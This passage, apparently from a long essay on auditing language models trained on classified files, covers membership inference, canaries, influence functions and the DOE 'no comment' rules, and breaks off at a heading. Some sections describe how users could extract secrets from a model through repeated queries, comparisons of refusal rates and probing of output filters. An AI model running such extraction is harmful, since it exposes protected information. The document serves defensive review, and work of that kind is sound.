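Both corrections require strong evidence. To keep the overall risk at 5%, Holm's method requires the most suspicious of 600 results to be one that luck would produce less than once in 12,000 tries. Ranking first among 20 models can never be that unlikely, so the reviewer has to assume something about the shape of the spread or estimate it from many questions together. The corrections may also leave no significant results. When Banaei and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method at a 5% limit to the documents in their OLMo 2 experiment, their main measure identified none of the documents the model had trained on, even when these made up half the candidates.

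Reviewers should therefore treat a flagged question as a lead. Asking it again in new words will expose a lucky run of answers, but a model whose training happened to make it favor the right impurity will favor it again. The questions about held-back documents better indicate how common such chance preferences are. If the reviewer flags 5% of them as well, most of the other flags are probably noise. An expert should then judge how easily a model could have guessed each of the remaining answers.

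Unusually low scores also matter, because an outsider with a comparable public model might notice that a sanitized model does badly on exactly the questions that the archive answers, and work out what the laboratory tried to remove. One method that Skow and colleagues tested pushed the probability of the correct answers below the retain model's level, on average across other languages.

Suppose the reviewer tests 300 classified facts and finds no trace of any. If 1% of the archive's facts had survived, the chance of missing them all in 300 random draws would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 1%, or 200 facts in an archive of 20,000. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a finding. This assumes random draws and a test that never misses.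 If the positive control shows that the test detects only 60% of the facts a model is known to hold, the limit after 300 clean trials rises to about 1.7%. The reviewer should test all of the few dozen facts that would do the most harm instead of sampling them.

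## Answers that confirm which public claims are true

Suppose the laboratory mixes Sealant Q in Mixer R, a machine also made up for this example, and the machine's speed is classified. Public websites give estimates of 400, 550, 700, 850 and 1,000 turns a minute, and the classified logs give 850. As with the four published causes of Sealant Q's cracking, a search for secret text would find nothing, because the model may have kept only a tendency to choose one of the public estimates.

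An outsider can detect such a preference by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model favored none of the five estimates, it would give the same one at least seven times in ten answers in only about one of every 230 sets of ten. A test based only on the model's most likely answer can miss a preference. If the logs raised the probability of 850 from 10% to 35% while a popular wrong estimate stayed at 40%, the most likely answer would still be wrong.

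### The "no comment" policy

Energy Department rules have long prohibited this kind of help. Section 1045.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification status of Restricted Data, or what they suspect is Restricted Data, in the open literature. The department's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) applies the policy to the daily work of staff and contractors. It defines a comment as any activity that would let a person without authorized access find classified information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate, so a nod could count as a comment.

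The policy exists because outsiders believe what cleared people say. Chavez (2020), in *DOE Gen-16 Rev 2 “No Comment” Policy*, a training briefing for Sandia staff, points out that outsiders may be unsure of what they have heard about the laboratory until an employee comments on it. Five estimates of a mixer's speed are of little use to someone who can't tell which is right, but an engineer who has read the logs could confirm the right one with a word. Livermore made the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment communicate in writing for much the same reason.

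The Department of Energy allows people with clearances to read, print, save and share unmarked publications that contain classified information. They may collect publications on a general subject such as uranium centrifuges, but may not limit the collection to those that contain classified information, presumably because the collection would then show which publications contain secrets. They may cite a well-known source if nearly all of it is unclassified and the citation doesn't point to the classified part. They may not annotate a source to show that a passage is classified or accurate. Anyone who does must submit the annotated copy for review and protect it as classified, even though the same book is still on sale. The rules are stricter for documents with classification markings. Staff who find one online may not save it on an unclassified computer or email anyone a link to it.

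A word or two can determine whether a writer reports a claim or vouches for it. In 2014 Kenneth Ford, a retired physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, submitted a memoir to the department for review. According to press coverage quoted in Isegoria's *Building the H Bomb* (2015), Ford offered to change "in fact" to "reportedly" in two places where he gave the explosive yields of bomb tests. Readers would still have seen the yields, but without Ford's assurance that they were right.

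Declining to answer can also confirm a claim. The Department of Energy warns that selective use of "no comment" may reveal that information is classified. If an engineer discusses a mixer's weight, color and manufacturer but won't discuss its speed, the listener learns that the speed is sensitive. The department suggests a reply such as "We do not comment on this type of information" for any question in a classified subject area. But it also lets staff who speak officially on such a subject comment on specific points they know are unclassified. These two pieces of advice are hard to combine, because each harmless question someone answers makes a refusal more revealing.

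The Department of Energy's classification office acknowledged in a newsletter, *From the Director's Office* (2005), that the original 1986 bulletin predated widespread use of the internet and did not clearly define "comment". The department revised the bulletin in 2011 and again in 2014. The 2014 revision appears to be the latest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*, a list last updated in December 2022, includes no later revision, and the department's own web page for the bulletin, *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2015), still presents the 2014 version.

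The bulletin cites section 1045.22, but the department rewrote the regulation in 2018 and moved the policy to section 1045.65. The older wording, as the bulletin quotes it, covered only classified information, while the current rule also covers information that a person suspects is classified.

### A model that answers in public

A sanitized model resembles a cleared person answering questions in public. Both have learned from classified files and mostly repeat what anyone could look up, but a listener can learn something from which claims they favor or avoid. No court or agency appears to have adopted this comparison. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to persons, which it defines to include individuals, companies and agencies but not software. However, the laboratory that releases the model counts as a person, and the bulletin's phrase "any activity" is broad enough that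 a classification official could treat the release as a comment.

The comparison is imperfect. An engineer can recognize a dangerous question and change the subject, but a model's preference affects its answers whether or not anyone intended it to. A user can also ask the model the same question thousands of times and compare its answers with those of public models. However, models often favor a wrong answer for no good reason, so a model's preference is weaker evidence than an engineer's word.

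That changes if the listener knows that the model trained on classified files. A strong preference for 850 would otherwise look like one more model's guess, but a foreign engineer who knows about the training might well try 850 first. A laboratory that advertises its model's classified training therefore makes every answer the model gives more credible, including the wrong ones.

Refusals can have the same effect as a selective "no comment". Suppose a user asks the model about each of the five speeds in turn. Because of the sanitizing, the model refuses 90% of the time when the question contains the classified figure and 5% of the time when it contains one of the others. A user who knows these rates, and who starts by giving each estimate a 20% chance, sees the model refuse to discuss 850. The chance that 850 is right is now

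(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22,

or about 82%. The user would have learned less from a model that openly gave 850 a probability of 70%. A filter that blocks any answer containing the classified figure has the same flaw, and a user could find the figure by trying each estimate until the filter blocked one.

One remedy, suggested by the department's advice to its staff, is to have the model refuse all questions about the speed of such mixers, whichever figure the user mentions. This makes the model less useful, especially if it also refuses questions about commercial machines. The reviewer can test the remedy on the matched groups of public facts, classified facts and plausible falsehoods. If the model refuses questions about the classified facts more often than questions about the falsehoods, its refusals reveal which claims are true. The reviewer should run the same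 comparison on the baseline, which may also refuse some questions because of ordinary safety training.

### Measuring a shift in preference

A model that refuses to name a speed may still assign one of the five estimates a higher probability than the others. A reviewer with access to the weights can calculate these probabilities directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model's knowledge in a similar way, by whether the model scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones. Because a correct answer can take several forms, such as "850 rpm" and "850 turns a minute", the reviewer should score them all.

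The reviewer can also restrict the model's output to the five estimates. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models tested, which had 135 million to 70 billion weights, answered more accurately when they had to choose from a fixed list. A list can help any model, including one that was never trained on the classified logs, so the reviewer needs to give both models the same list.

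Suppose the baseline gives each estimate 20%, while the sanitized model gives 850 a probability of 70% and each of the others 7.5%. A common measure of the difference between two such sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write *p* for the sanitized model's probability for an estimate and *q* for the baseline's. The divergence is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) over all five estimates:

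0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.2) + 4 × 0.075 × log₂(0.075/0.2) = 1.265 − 0.425 = 0.84 bits.

A yes-or-no answer that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities gives one bit of information. Identifying one of five equally likely speeds with certainty would take log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the sanitized model has moved a little over a third of the way to certainty. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely speeds.

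The shift could reduce the number of trials someone needs to find the right speed. Trying the five speeds in random order takes three trials on average. Starting with the speed the model rates most likely reduces the average to 1.75, if the model is right as often as its probabilities imply.

The divergence measures how far the model's preferences have moved, but not whether they have moved toward the truth. It would also be 0.84 bits if the model favored the wrong speed, 400, just as strongly. The reviewer knows that the right speed is 850, and should also calculate the gain on that answer, which is log₂(0.7/0.2), or 1.81 bits. If the model favored 400, this would be a loss of 1.42 bits.

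A serious leak can also produce only a small divergence. Suppose unlearning has pushed the probability of 850 down to 2%, leaving 24.5% for each of the other four speeds. The divergence from the baseline is only 0.22 bits, because the model spreads nearly all of its probability evenly over the four wrong estimates. But 850 would still be easy to pick out, because its probability is so much lower than the others.

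The reviewer should repeat the measurement with the question reworded and the estimates reordered. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a model as knowing a fact only if it can answer correctly across a range of contexts with the same meaning. If the model stops preferring 850 when the reviewer lists it last, the preference probably came more from the order of the list than from the logs.

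### Whether better reasoning explains the shift

A model can arrive at a preference for the right speed from public sources alone. Suppose a public photograph shows the label on Mixer R's motor, and an old catalogue gives the speeds at which that motor runs well. A good engineer who combined the two would rule out 400 and 1,000 and lean towards 850. If the baseline is a weaker model that misses the connection, it will stay at 20% for each speed, and the reviewer will mistake the sanitized model's better reasoning for knowledge from the logs. The baseline therefore has to match the sanitized model in general ability, which is the main reason to use an exact twin here.

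Even a twin may reason less well than the sanitized model, because training on the classified files can improve a model's general skill with machinery. The reviewer can measure this difference with disputed questions that the classified files do not cover. For example, public sources might disagree about the speeds of 40 commercial mixers that the laboratory has never used for secret work. The laboratory can measure those speeds and keep the results unpublished until the test is over. If the sanitized model is better at weighing public evidence, it should also shift towards the truth on these questions.

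Suppose the sanitized model gains an average of 1.1 bits over the baseline on the true answer for the 40 disputes that the classified files settle, and 0.3 bits for the 40 that they don't. Better reasoning could plausibly account for 0.3 of the 1.1 bits, and the remaining 0.8 or so probably came from the files. If the gain were 1.1 bits in both groups, the reviewer would have no evidence of this kind of residue, however often the model picked the right speed.

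The two groups must have similar numbers of competing estimates and similar amounts of public evidence, and the baseline should start out about equally unsure on both. If the baseline already gives the true answer a probability of 85%, the sanitized model can gain at most 0.23 bits, so a group full of such questions would make better reasoning look unimportant. The reviewer should also search the archive for the commercial mixers, since an engineer may have tested one of them decades ago. A conclusion about the whole group doesn't settle the case of Mixer R, where the sanitized model may favor 850 by chance.

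Asking the models to answer immediately provides another clue. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes testing for stored facts by having a model answer without thinking first, so that inference isn't mistaken for storage. If the sanitized model favors 850 only after working through the photograph and the catalogue, reasoning is a more likely explanation than memory. An immediate preference is stronger evidence of memory but doesn't prove it, because models can do some reasoning without writing it down.

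The reviewer can also ask the sanitized model to argue for its choice, then give that argument to the baseline. If the argument uses only public facts and moves the baseline to 70% as well, public evidence may be enough to support the preference. But a fluent argument might move the baseline toward any speed, so the reviewer should also have the sanitized model argue for the other four speeds at the same length, and check that those arguments move the baseline less. Even then, the sanitized model may have retrieved the speed from memory first and constructed the argument afterwards.

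### What the reviewers can publish

If the reviewers publish that the model failed the question about Mixer R, anyone with access to the model can ask it for the speed, see which estimate it gives and conclude that 850 is right. The finding would count as a comment under the bulletin's definition, even though it contains no figure. Publishing the questions that the model passed would be risky too, because their presence on the test suggests that the classified files contain the answers.

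The Department of Energy's bulletin already allows cleared people to give the results of a review of a public document only to the person who submitted it, and forbids them to tell others without authorized access that a review is taking place. The person who submitted the document might still reveal the results. Officials asked Kenneth Ford to remove sixty passages from his book, according to Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the requested cuts ranged from one sentence to several paragraphs, and that Ford told the department they would destroy the book. When the book came out in 2015, press coverage described some of the passages at issue, so readers could learn what had worried the officials, which they could not have learned from the book alone. A list of the questions that a model failed would be similarly useful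 to an outsider, so the laboratory should keep it classified.

Repairing the model can give away the same information. If the laboratory releases a second version that differs from the first mainly in its answers about mixers, a user who has both can see what changed. In the memorandum accompanying the bulletin, the department similarly warns that wiping computers on which staff have read a possibly classified document may draw attention to the document. The laboratory should therefore finish the review before it shares any version. If it has to repair a model that people already have, retraining it more broadly would also change many unrelated answers, making the changes about mixers harder to find.

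The reviewers can probably publish their method, the number of questions and an overall result, subject to a classification review. A breakdown by subject is riskier, because a single failure listed under "mixing equipment" could reveal the question. Outsiders would have to take the published summary largely on trust, even though the laboratory has an interest in a favorable verdict. A cleared team from another laboratory that had no part in training the model could at least repeat the test with its own questions.

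## Tracing an answer to particular training records

Besides comparing what two models know, the reviewer can start from a particular record, such as the 1974 report on Alloy K, and look for its traces in the sanitized model. Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for whether a record was in a model's training data. It grew out of privacy research and now figures in copyright disputes, in most of which nobody outside the company knows what the model trained on. Here the laboratory's logs list the 1974 report, so the reviewer already knows it was in the training data and uses the tests to find out whether sanitizing removed its traces.

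### From a record's loss to a calibrated score

The test begins with the model's loss on the record, which is the training penalty averaged over the record's tokens. Suppose the sanitized model's loss on the 1974 report is 2.25. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, but the loss alone is weak evidence that the model trained on the report. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that some text is easy for any model to predict. For example, a page of standard safety warnings would have a low loss even in a model that had never trained on it.

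The reviewer then subtracts the sanitized model's loss on the report from the baseline's, a calibration that *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) also describes. If the baseline's loss is 2.60, the sanitized model's is lower by 0.35 per token. That difference could still be chance, so the reviewer needs to know how much the loss varies among models that never trained on the report. Suppose the laboratory trains 50 such models, and their losses average 2.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The sanitized model's loss is then 3.5 standard deviations below the average. If the losses follow a bell curve, only about one in 4,300 models that never trained on the report would have a loss that low, which is the test's false positive rate at that threshold.

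The strongest tests also use models that did train on the record. If their losses average 2.20 with the same spread, a loss of 2.25 is about 400 times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it didn't. The reviewer may not be able to use this second group, because a sanitized model might keep a much weaker trace of the record than an ordinary one.

Even the strong version does poorly on single records. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 of them as references in each main test. Under ordinary training conditions, the ranking score stayed below 0.7 at every size, where guessing gives 0.5. Each training set was a random half of a larger pool, so 1,000 records picked at random would include about 500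 that the model had trained on. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores, 713 were in the training set and 287 were false alarms.

Training records are easier to detect when a model has trained on them repeatedly. When one model went through its data ten times, the ranking score rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last. A laboratory with a small archive may well train on it more than once.

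### Why an outsider can't prove it

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, considered authors and publishers who want to convince a court that a company trained a model on their work. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model trained on everything except the disputed work. Measuring that false alarm rate requires training such models, and an outsider has neither the rest of the company's data nor the computing power. They conclude that no membership test, existing or future, can give convincing evidence that arbitrary data was used to train a large commercial model.

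Their case is mostly logical and rests on the failure of the available substitutes. Some researchers estimate false alarms from documents published after the model's training data ended. Such documents mention newer events, and earlier studies had found that people could tell them from the training documents without consulting the model. Using documents from just before and just after the cutoff removes most of the difference, but it covers very little of the data, and the cutoffs developers announce aren't always accurate.

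Another substitute is to compare a published work with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in their text, because reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan sites repeat the name. Similarly, if people have discussed a leaked page of the 1974 report on web forums, a model trained on those forums may assign the page a high probability without having trained on it.

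Later measurements show that a badly chosen comparison can easily create a false signal. Nik Khah (2026) looked up the exact number of times sentences from six novels appeared in the training data of two open model families in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*. The loss test did only slightly better than guessing, and no better for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. It worked well on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but those lines appear in so many places that the result can't show whether a model learned them from a particular collection.

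Nik Khah also changed one word in each of 92 sentences. The models scored the original higher in over 90% of pairs, and the margin was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times in training. The higher scores came from the author's choice of word. A reviewer who swaps a word in the 1974 report and finds that the sanitized model scores the original higher learns something only if the baseline model does not do the same.

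Tests for whether a record was in the training data can also wrongly flag records that resemble it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined a trial in which a company accused of training on private data responds with new records that closely resemble those the auditor identified. In image classifiers, they found that false positive rates on such records could be several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. A test might therefore flag an unclassified paper by the 1974 report's author even if the model never trained on it. One response is to count close matches as members, but Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that someone who tampers with the training data can still make existing tests perform well below random guessing.

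*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) partly answers this objection with a way to limit the share of wrong identifications, but the method needs a set of records that the model definitely didn't train on. An outsider would struggle to assemble a fair set, while a laboratory can reserve one before training. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept membership tests as sound when the tester controls the training.

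### Withheld records

The best preparation is to withhold a random share of the classified records from training. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 comparable reports and withholds 500 at random. After the laboratory sanitizes the model, the reviewer scores all 1,000 reports against the baseline and sets the threshold so that 5 of the withheld reports, or 1%, exceed it. If 40 of the 500 reports used in training exceed it, about 5 of those are probably false alarms, and the model probably retains traces of the rest. If only 6 do, the test has found no sign that the model retains traces of the reports.

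The records to withhold from training must be chosen by lottery, because if engineers withhold the most sensitive reports, any difference in scores may come from the subject matter. The reviewer, not the laboratory, should run the lottery. With the Harry Potter books, a model can learn withheld text from quotations and summaries elsewhere. Classified records largely avoid this problem, since nobody outside quotes them and the laboratory has also withheld their drafts and summaries.

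Withheld records also limit how confident a reviewer can be about a single report. If the reviewer names one trained report in advance and no trace of it remains, the chance that it outscores all 500 withheld reports is 1 in 501. But if the reviewer checks all 500 trained reports, about one of them will outscore every withheld report by luck. Banaei and colleagues had the same problem with their coin-flip pairs, which gave clear results for collections but rarely for a single document.

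The laboratory's logs of training order allow another test of whether a model was trained on the archive as a whole, even if the laboratory withheld no records from training. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the fact that models tend to remember later training text better than earlier text. They checked whether a model assigned higher probabilities to documents that came later in the training order. Because the developer had shuffled the documents, a model with no connection to that training run would show such a relationship only by chance, and the probability of one at least as strong as that observed can be calculated exactly. Across more than 40 further-trained versions of open models, that probability was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases.

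A reviewer could test whether how well the model predicts each classified file correlates with the order in which it was trained on them, provided that the laboratory shuffled the files before training. Public knowledge can make a file easy to predict, but it has no connection to the file's position in a shuffled order, so a correlation would show that the model retained something from the training. The test would not identify which files it came from. The laboratory should also shuffle the files again before using them for unlearning, because unlearning them in the same order could also create a correlation.

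### Canaries

A canary is a random, meaningless record that the laboratory plants in the training data to test for its traces later. The laboratory lists 1,000 codes in the same format, picks one at random and adds it to the files in a line such as "Sample reference: 4-7-0-2-9". After sanitizing, the reviewer calculates the model's loss on the line with each of the 1,000 codes and ranks the codes by loss.

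If the planted code ranks first, the chance of that without training on it is 1 in 1,000. The model may well favor some codes for reasons of its own, such as a run of repeated digits. But only one code can rank first, and the draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. In general, for *N* equally likely codes,

chance that the planted code ranks *k*th or better without training ≤ *k*/*N*.

Zhang and colleagues accept this as proof because it doesn't require a model trained without the record. The code must be chosen at random and appear nowhere else in the data.

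Using several canaries can reveal a weaker trace than using one. If the laboratory plants 20, each with its own list and draw, about two should land in the top tenth of their lists by luck. Nine or more would land there by luck only about once in 17,000 tries.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a watermark. A developer can use a secret random key to favor certain words in a text, and a model trained on that text is then slightly more likely to use the same words. The second is a long passage that the model repeats and could hardly have produced by chance. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. That rate would be very low for a distinctive fifty-word passage from the 1974 report, but for the figure of 437 parts per million it would be about 1 in 16 even with a single prompt,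 if ordinary metallurgy left only 16 plausible values.

Canary results are hard to generalize. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, planted codes in the data for the further training of finished models. They measured

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*,

where *r* is the planted code's rank. With 10,000 codes, a code in first place has an exposure of 13.3, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1.

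How the code appeared in training mattered most. In some examples, the input contained the code and the model learned to copy it into its answer. After 64 repetitions of these, a 20-billion-weight model had a median exposure below 1.2 when researchers tested it with the code hidden. When the training input left the code out and the model had to produce it from memory, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. Training a model to summarize reports included in its input may therefore leave a much weaker trace than training it to answer questions about them from memory. A laboratory's canaries have to match the kind of training it uses.

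The strength of a code's trace also depended on when the model saw it and which other canaries were in the training data. In the 20-billion-weight model, codes seen late in training left a stronger trace than early ones when the training steps stayed the same size, but almost no trace when the steps shrank over time. In a model that handles images, adding other, more frequent canaries moved the typical code that appeared once from about 1,160th place to about 160th out of 20,000, although its own training examples hadn't changed. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise against treating a low reading under one set of conditions as evidence of low risk under another.

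People can also tamper with canaries. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that someone who recognizes canaries could filter them out before training, though simple statistical features could not distinguish the paper's genetic canaries from real sequences. A clerk cleaning scanned reports might mistake a random string for a scanning error and delete it. A more serious risk is that the sanitizing team knows the strings and targets them, so the reviewer should keep the list from that team.

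Canaries do make it easier for outsiders to verify a verdict. They contain no secrets, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* notes that developers can inspect them freely, so an auditor without a clearance could draw the codes and check their ranks.

### Influence functions

A reviewer who already has a suspicious answer can work backwards and ask which training records contributed most to it. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how the answer would change if the laboratory left a record out. It does so by calculating how the finished weights would shift if the record counted slightly less. For a record *z* and an answer *q*,

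influence(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*),

where *g*(*z*) is the list of slopes that the record produces at the finished weights and *g*(*q*) is the list for the answer. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the record also made the answer more probable. *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the rest of the training data holds the weights loosely.

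The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is seldom true of language models, and nobody can compute *H* exactly for billions of weights. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three common approximations on small models. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another without the sentences that supported certain facts, then looked at facts that only the first had learned. A good method should rank the removed sentences highest for those facts.

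In the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, at most 35% of the ten sentences with the highest influence on a fact mentioned both halves of it, such as Warsaw and Poland, in one collection and at most 26% in the other. Many of the rest mentioned only one half. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated a fact.

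Different methods also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models. Some used gradients, others the model's internal states, and others the similarity of the texts or the words they shared. Agreement between these families was low and depended on the task. A reviewer who tries several methods could probably find one that traces the answer to the thesis and another that traces it to the 1974 report.

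The exact calculation by Ilyas and Engstrom is far more accurate, but it needs the full record of training and a separate pass back through it for every question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of passes by measuring combinations of questions, but the largest language model tested had 92 million weights. A laboratory whose training on classified data was short might be able to run the exact calculation for a few important questions.

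For everything else, influence scores mainly help a cleared expert choose which records to read. The laboratory can then retrain the model without the records that seem to have produced the answer and see whether the answer changes. This can take a lot of computing time. The experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

### Shared errors

A mistake is stronger evidence than a correct answer that a model learned from a particular record, because mistakes are harder to reach independently. A correct answer raises suspicion, as the accuracy of *The Progressive*'s article did in 1979, but anyone who reasons well can reach it. Suppose a typist preparing the 1976 summary of the Alloy K work turned 437 parts per million into 473. Sound metallurgical reasoning leads to a value between 430 and 445, so if the sanitized model gives 473, it very likely learned it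 from the summary.

Suppose models trained with the files answer 437 in 60% of attempts, and models trained without them do so in 10%. That answer is then six times as likely with the files as without. If the rates for the mistaken answer 473 are 30% and 0.1%, that answer is 300 times as likely with the files. A mistake is stronger evidence of training on the files when models trained without them rarely make it.

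This reasoning fails if both sides drew on the same faulty public source. A handbook might have misprinted the figure as 473 in 1970, and the typist might have copied it. The reviewer should therefore search the open literature for the wrong figure as carefully as for the right one. Some mistakes are also easy to make independently, such as forgetting to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than like models derived from them. If the baseline also gives 473, the mistake is common and isn't evidence of classified training.

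Archives often contain correction slips and revised editions that record errors, so cleared staff can compile a list of known mistakes before testing. The list will be short, and many of the mistakes will have left no trace in the model. Finding none of them in the model's answers is therefore only weak evidence that it kept no classified knowledge, but finding one rare error with no public source could be the strongest single piece of evidence in the review. That evidence would have to stay classified, like the list of questions that the model failed.

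### Facts that outlast their records

Most of these methods look for traces of a record, but a model can retain a fact after all traces of the record's wording are gone. Unlearning might raise the sanitized model's loss on the 1974 report until it matches the baseline's. The model could still answer 437 to a question in different words, because its link between the figure and Alloy K no longer depended on the report's wording.

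The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues shows that a model's ability to answer a factual question can depend only weakly on particular sentences. In one collection, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned one. The share of facts that the new model got right fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Some relevant sentences probably escaped the filter, and the model may have guessed other answers or inferred them from related facts. A laboratory therefore can't assume that removing the documents that state a secret will prevent a model from producing it.

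Conversely, a model may carry a measurable trace of a report but be practically unable to repeat it. Hayes and colleagues tried to recover the 713 records that their test had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Removing the canaries doesn't show that the facts are gone either. A random code has no connection to anything else the model has learned, so unlearning can probably erase it without much effect on other knowledge, but the behavior of Alloy K is connected to a lot of ordinary metallurgy. The laboratory could make the test more realistic by planting facts about a fictitious alloy, worded in several ways, and asking about them after the sanitizing. If the model can still give the fictitious alloy's melting point, the sanitizing has failed, but the reviewer still has to ask about Alloy K even if it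 can't.

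## Public facts that become classified when combined

Suppose a patent lists Resin T, another invented material, as an ingredient of Sealant Q, and a trade directory shows that only one factory makes Resin T. Neither fact is secret. Together, however, they show that a fire at that factory could stop the supply of the sealant, which the laboratory may have good reason to keep secret. If a sanitized model's answer describes this risk, a reviewer who checks each fact in the answer separately will find both in public sources and may see nothing to investigate.

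### Association and compilation

Federal rules allow officials to classify combinations of this kind. For nuclear information, these are in section 1045.130(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations, which distinguishes association from compilation. Association applies when combining two or more different unclassified facts in a specific way produces a classified statement, as with the resin and the factory. If a writer marks each passage of a document separately, every fact in the association must carry the classification of the combined statement, so a line copied from the trade directory could be marked Secret.

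A compilation is a large number of pieces, often similar, whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classification. An outsider would learn almost nothing from one purchase order for Sealant Q, but could see from a complete ten-year set how production rose and fell. Officials never mark the passages of a compilation separately, so the whole document is classified.

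The earlier version of *Classification by association or compilation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, let trained classifiers decide when a compilation's completeness or comprehensiveness added enough value to justify classifying it. The current version, which took effect in 2019, adds selection and arrangement as grounds, but classifiers may now classify a compilation only if a topic in a classification guide covers it. Otherwise, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides.

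*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rule for most secrets other than Restricted Data. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards and that the separate items don't reveal. Officials can't classify a compilation just because it is complete. The order also covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so it doesn't apply to a private citizen's collection of newspaper cuttings. Restricted Data has no such limit, so an outsider who combines public facts could produce a "born secret", meaning information that is classified from the moment it is created.

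Both rules appear to be in force. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, treated the executive order as current in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

Neither rule mentions AI models. But if the director decided that a model's training amounted to a classified compilation, the whole weights file would be classified, because a compilation has no separately marked parts to remove.

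### The mosaic argument in court

American courts call this reasoning the mosaic theory, and have considered it mostly in cases where someone sought information the government withheld. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over government surveillance and asked whether the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The federal appeals court in Washington let the government refuse to answer. It compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic, in which an analyst fits together thousands of harmless-looking pieces until the whole becomes clear.

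The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case began with a Freedom of Information Act request for the names of the researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, a secret CIA program on controlling human behavior. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names, along with the names of institutions that a foreign analyst might use to identify them. The decision rested on a law protecting intelligence sources, so it is a precedent for withholding individual pieces of information, not for classifying a combination of public facts. The 1979 *Progressive* case came closer to the latter, because the judge objected to an article that combined concepts not previously published together.

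One objection to the mosaic theory is that it could cover almost any fact. An agency doesn't have to show that a bus timetable is sensitive by itself, only that somebody might combine it with other information, which the agency need not specify. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati raised this objection in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), when the government used the theory to defend closing certain deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks. The court saw no limit to the argument, which could have closed any public hearing, and ruled against the government. Other appeals courts accepted similar claims in that period.

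David Pozen's 2005 article in the Yale Law Journal, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, is the best-known criticism of the mosaic theory. Pozen considers the theory basically valid, because analysts do piece information together this way, but he objects that agencies have used it to make claims nobody could disprove and that judges have mostly deferred to them. He wants judges to examine such claims more closely.

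The government replies that only officials who know the related secrets can tell which additional fact would expose them. The Supreme Court gave the same reason for deferring to the CIA in *Sims*. Officials add that explaining the danger in detail would itself expose the secrets, and that they can't take back a fact once they have released it. These are good reasons for secrecy in some cases, but, as Pozen complains, officials could give the same reasons when their claim of danger is mistaken.

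AI models could make some mosaic claims testable. If an agency says that releasing one more document would reveal a secret, a cleared team could give a public model everything already released, with and without that document, and compare how often it works out the secret. A much higher rate with the document would support the agency's claim, while a small difference would be weaker evidence against it, because a foreign service may have information that the team doesn't know about.

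### Why a model makes the problem harder

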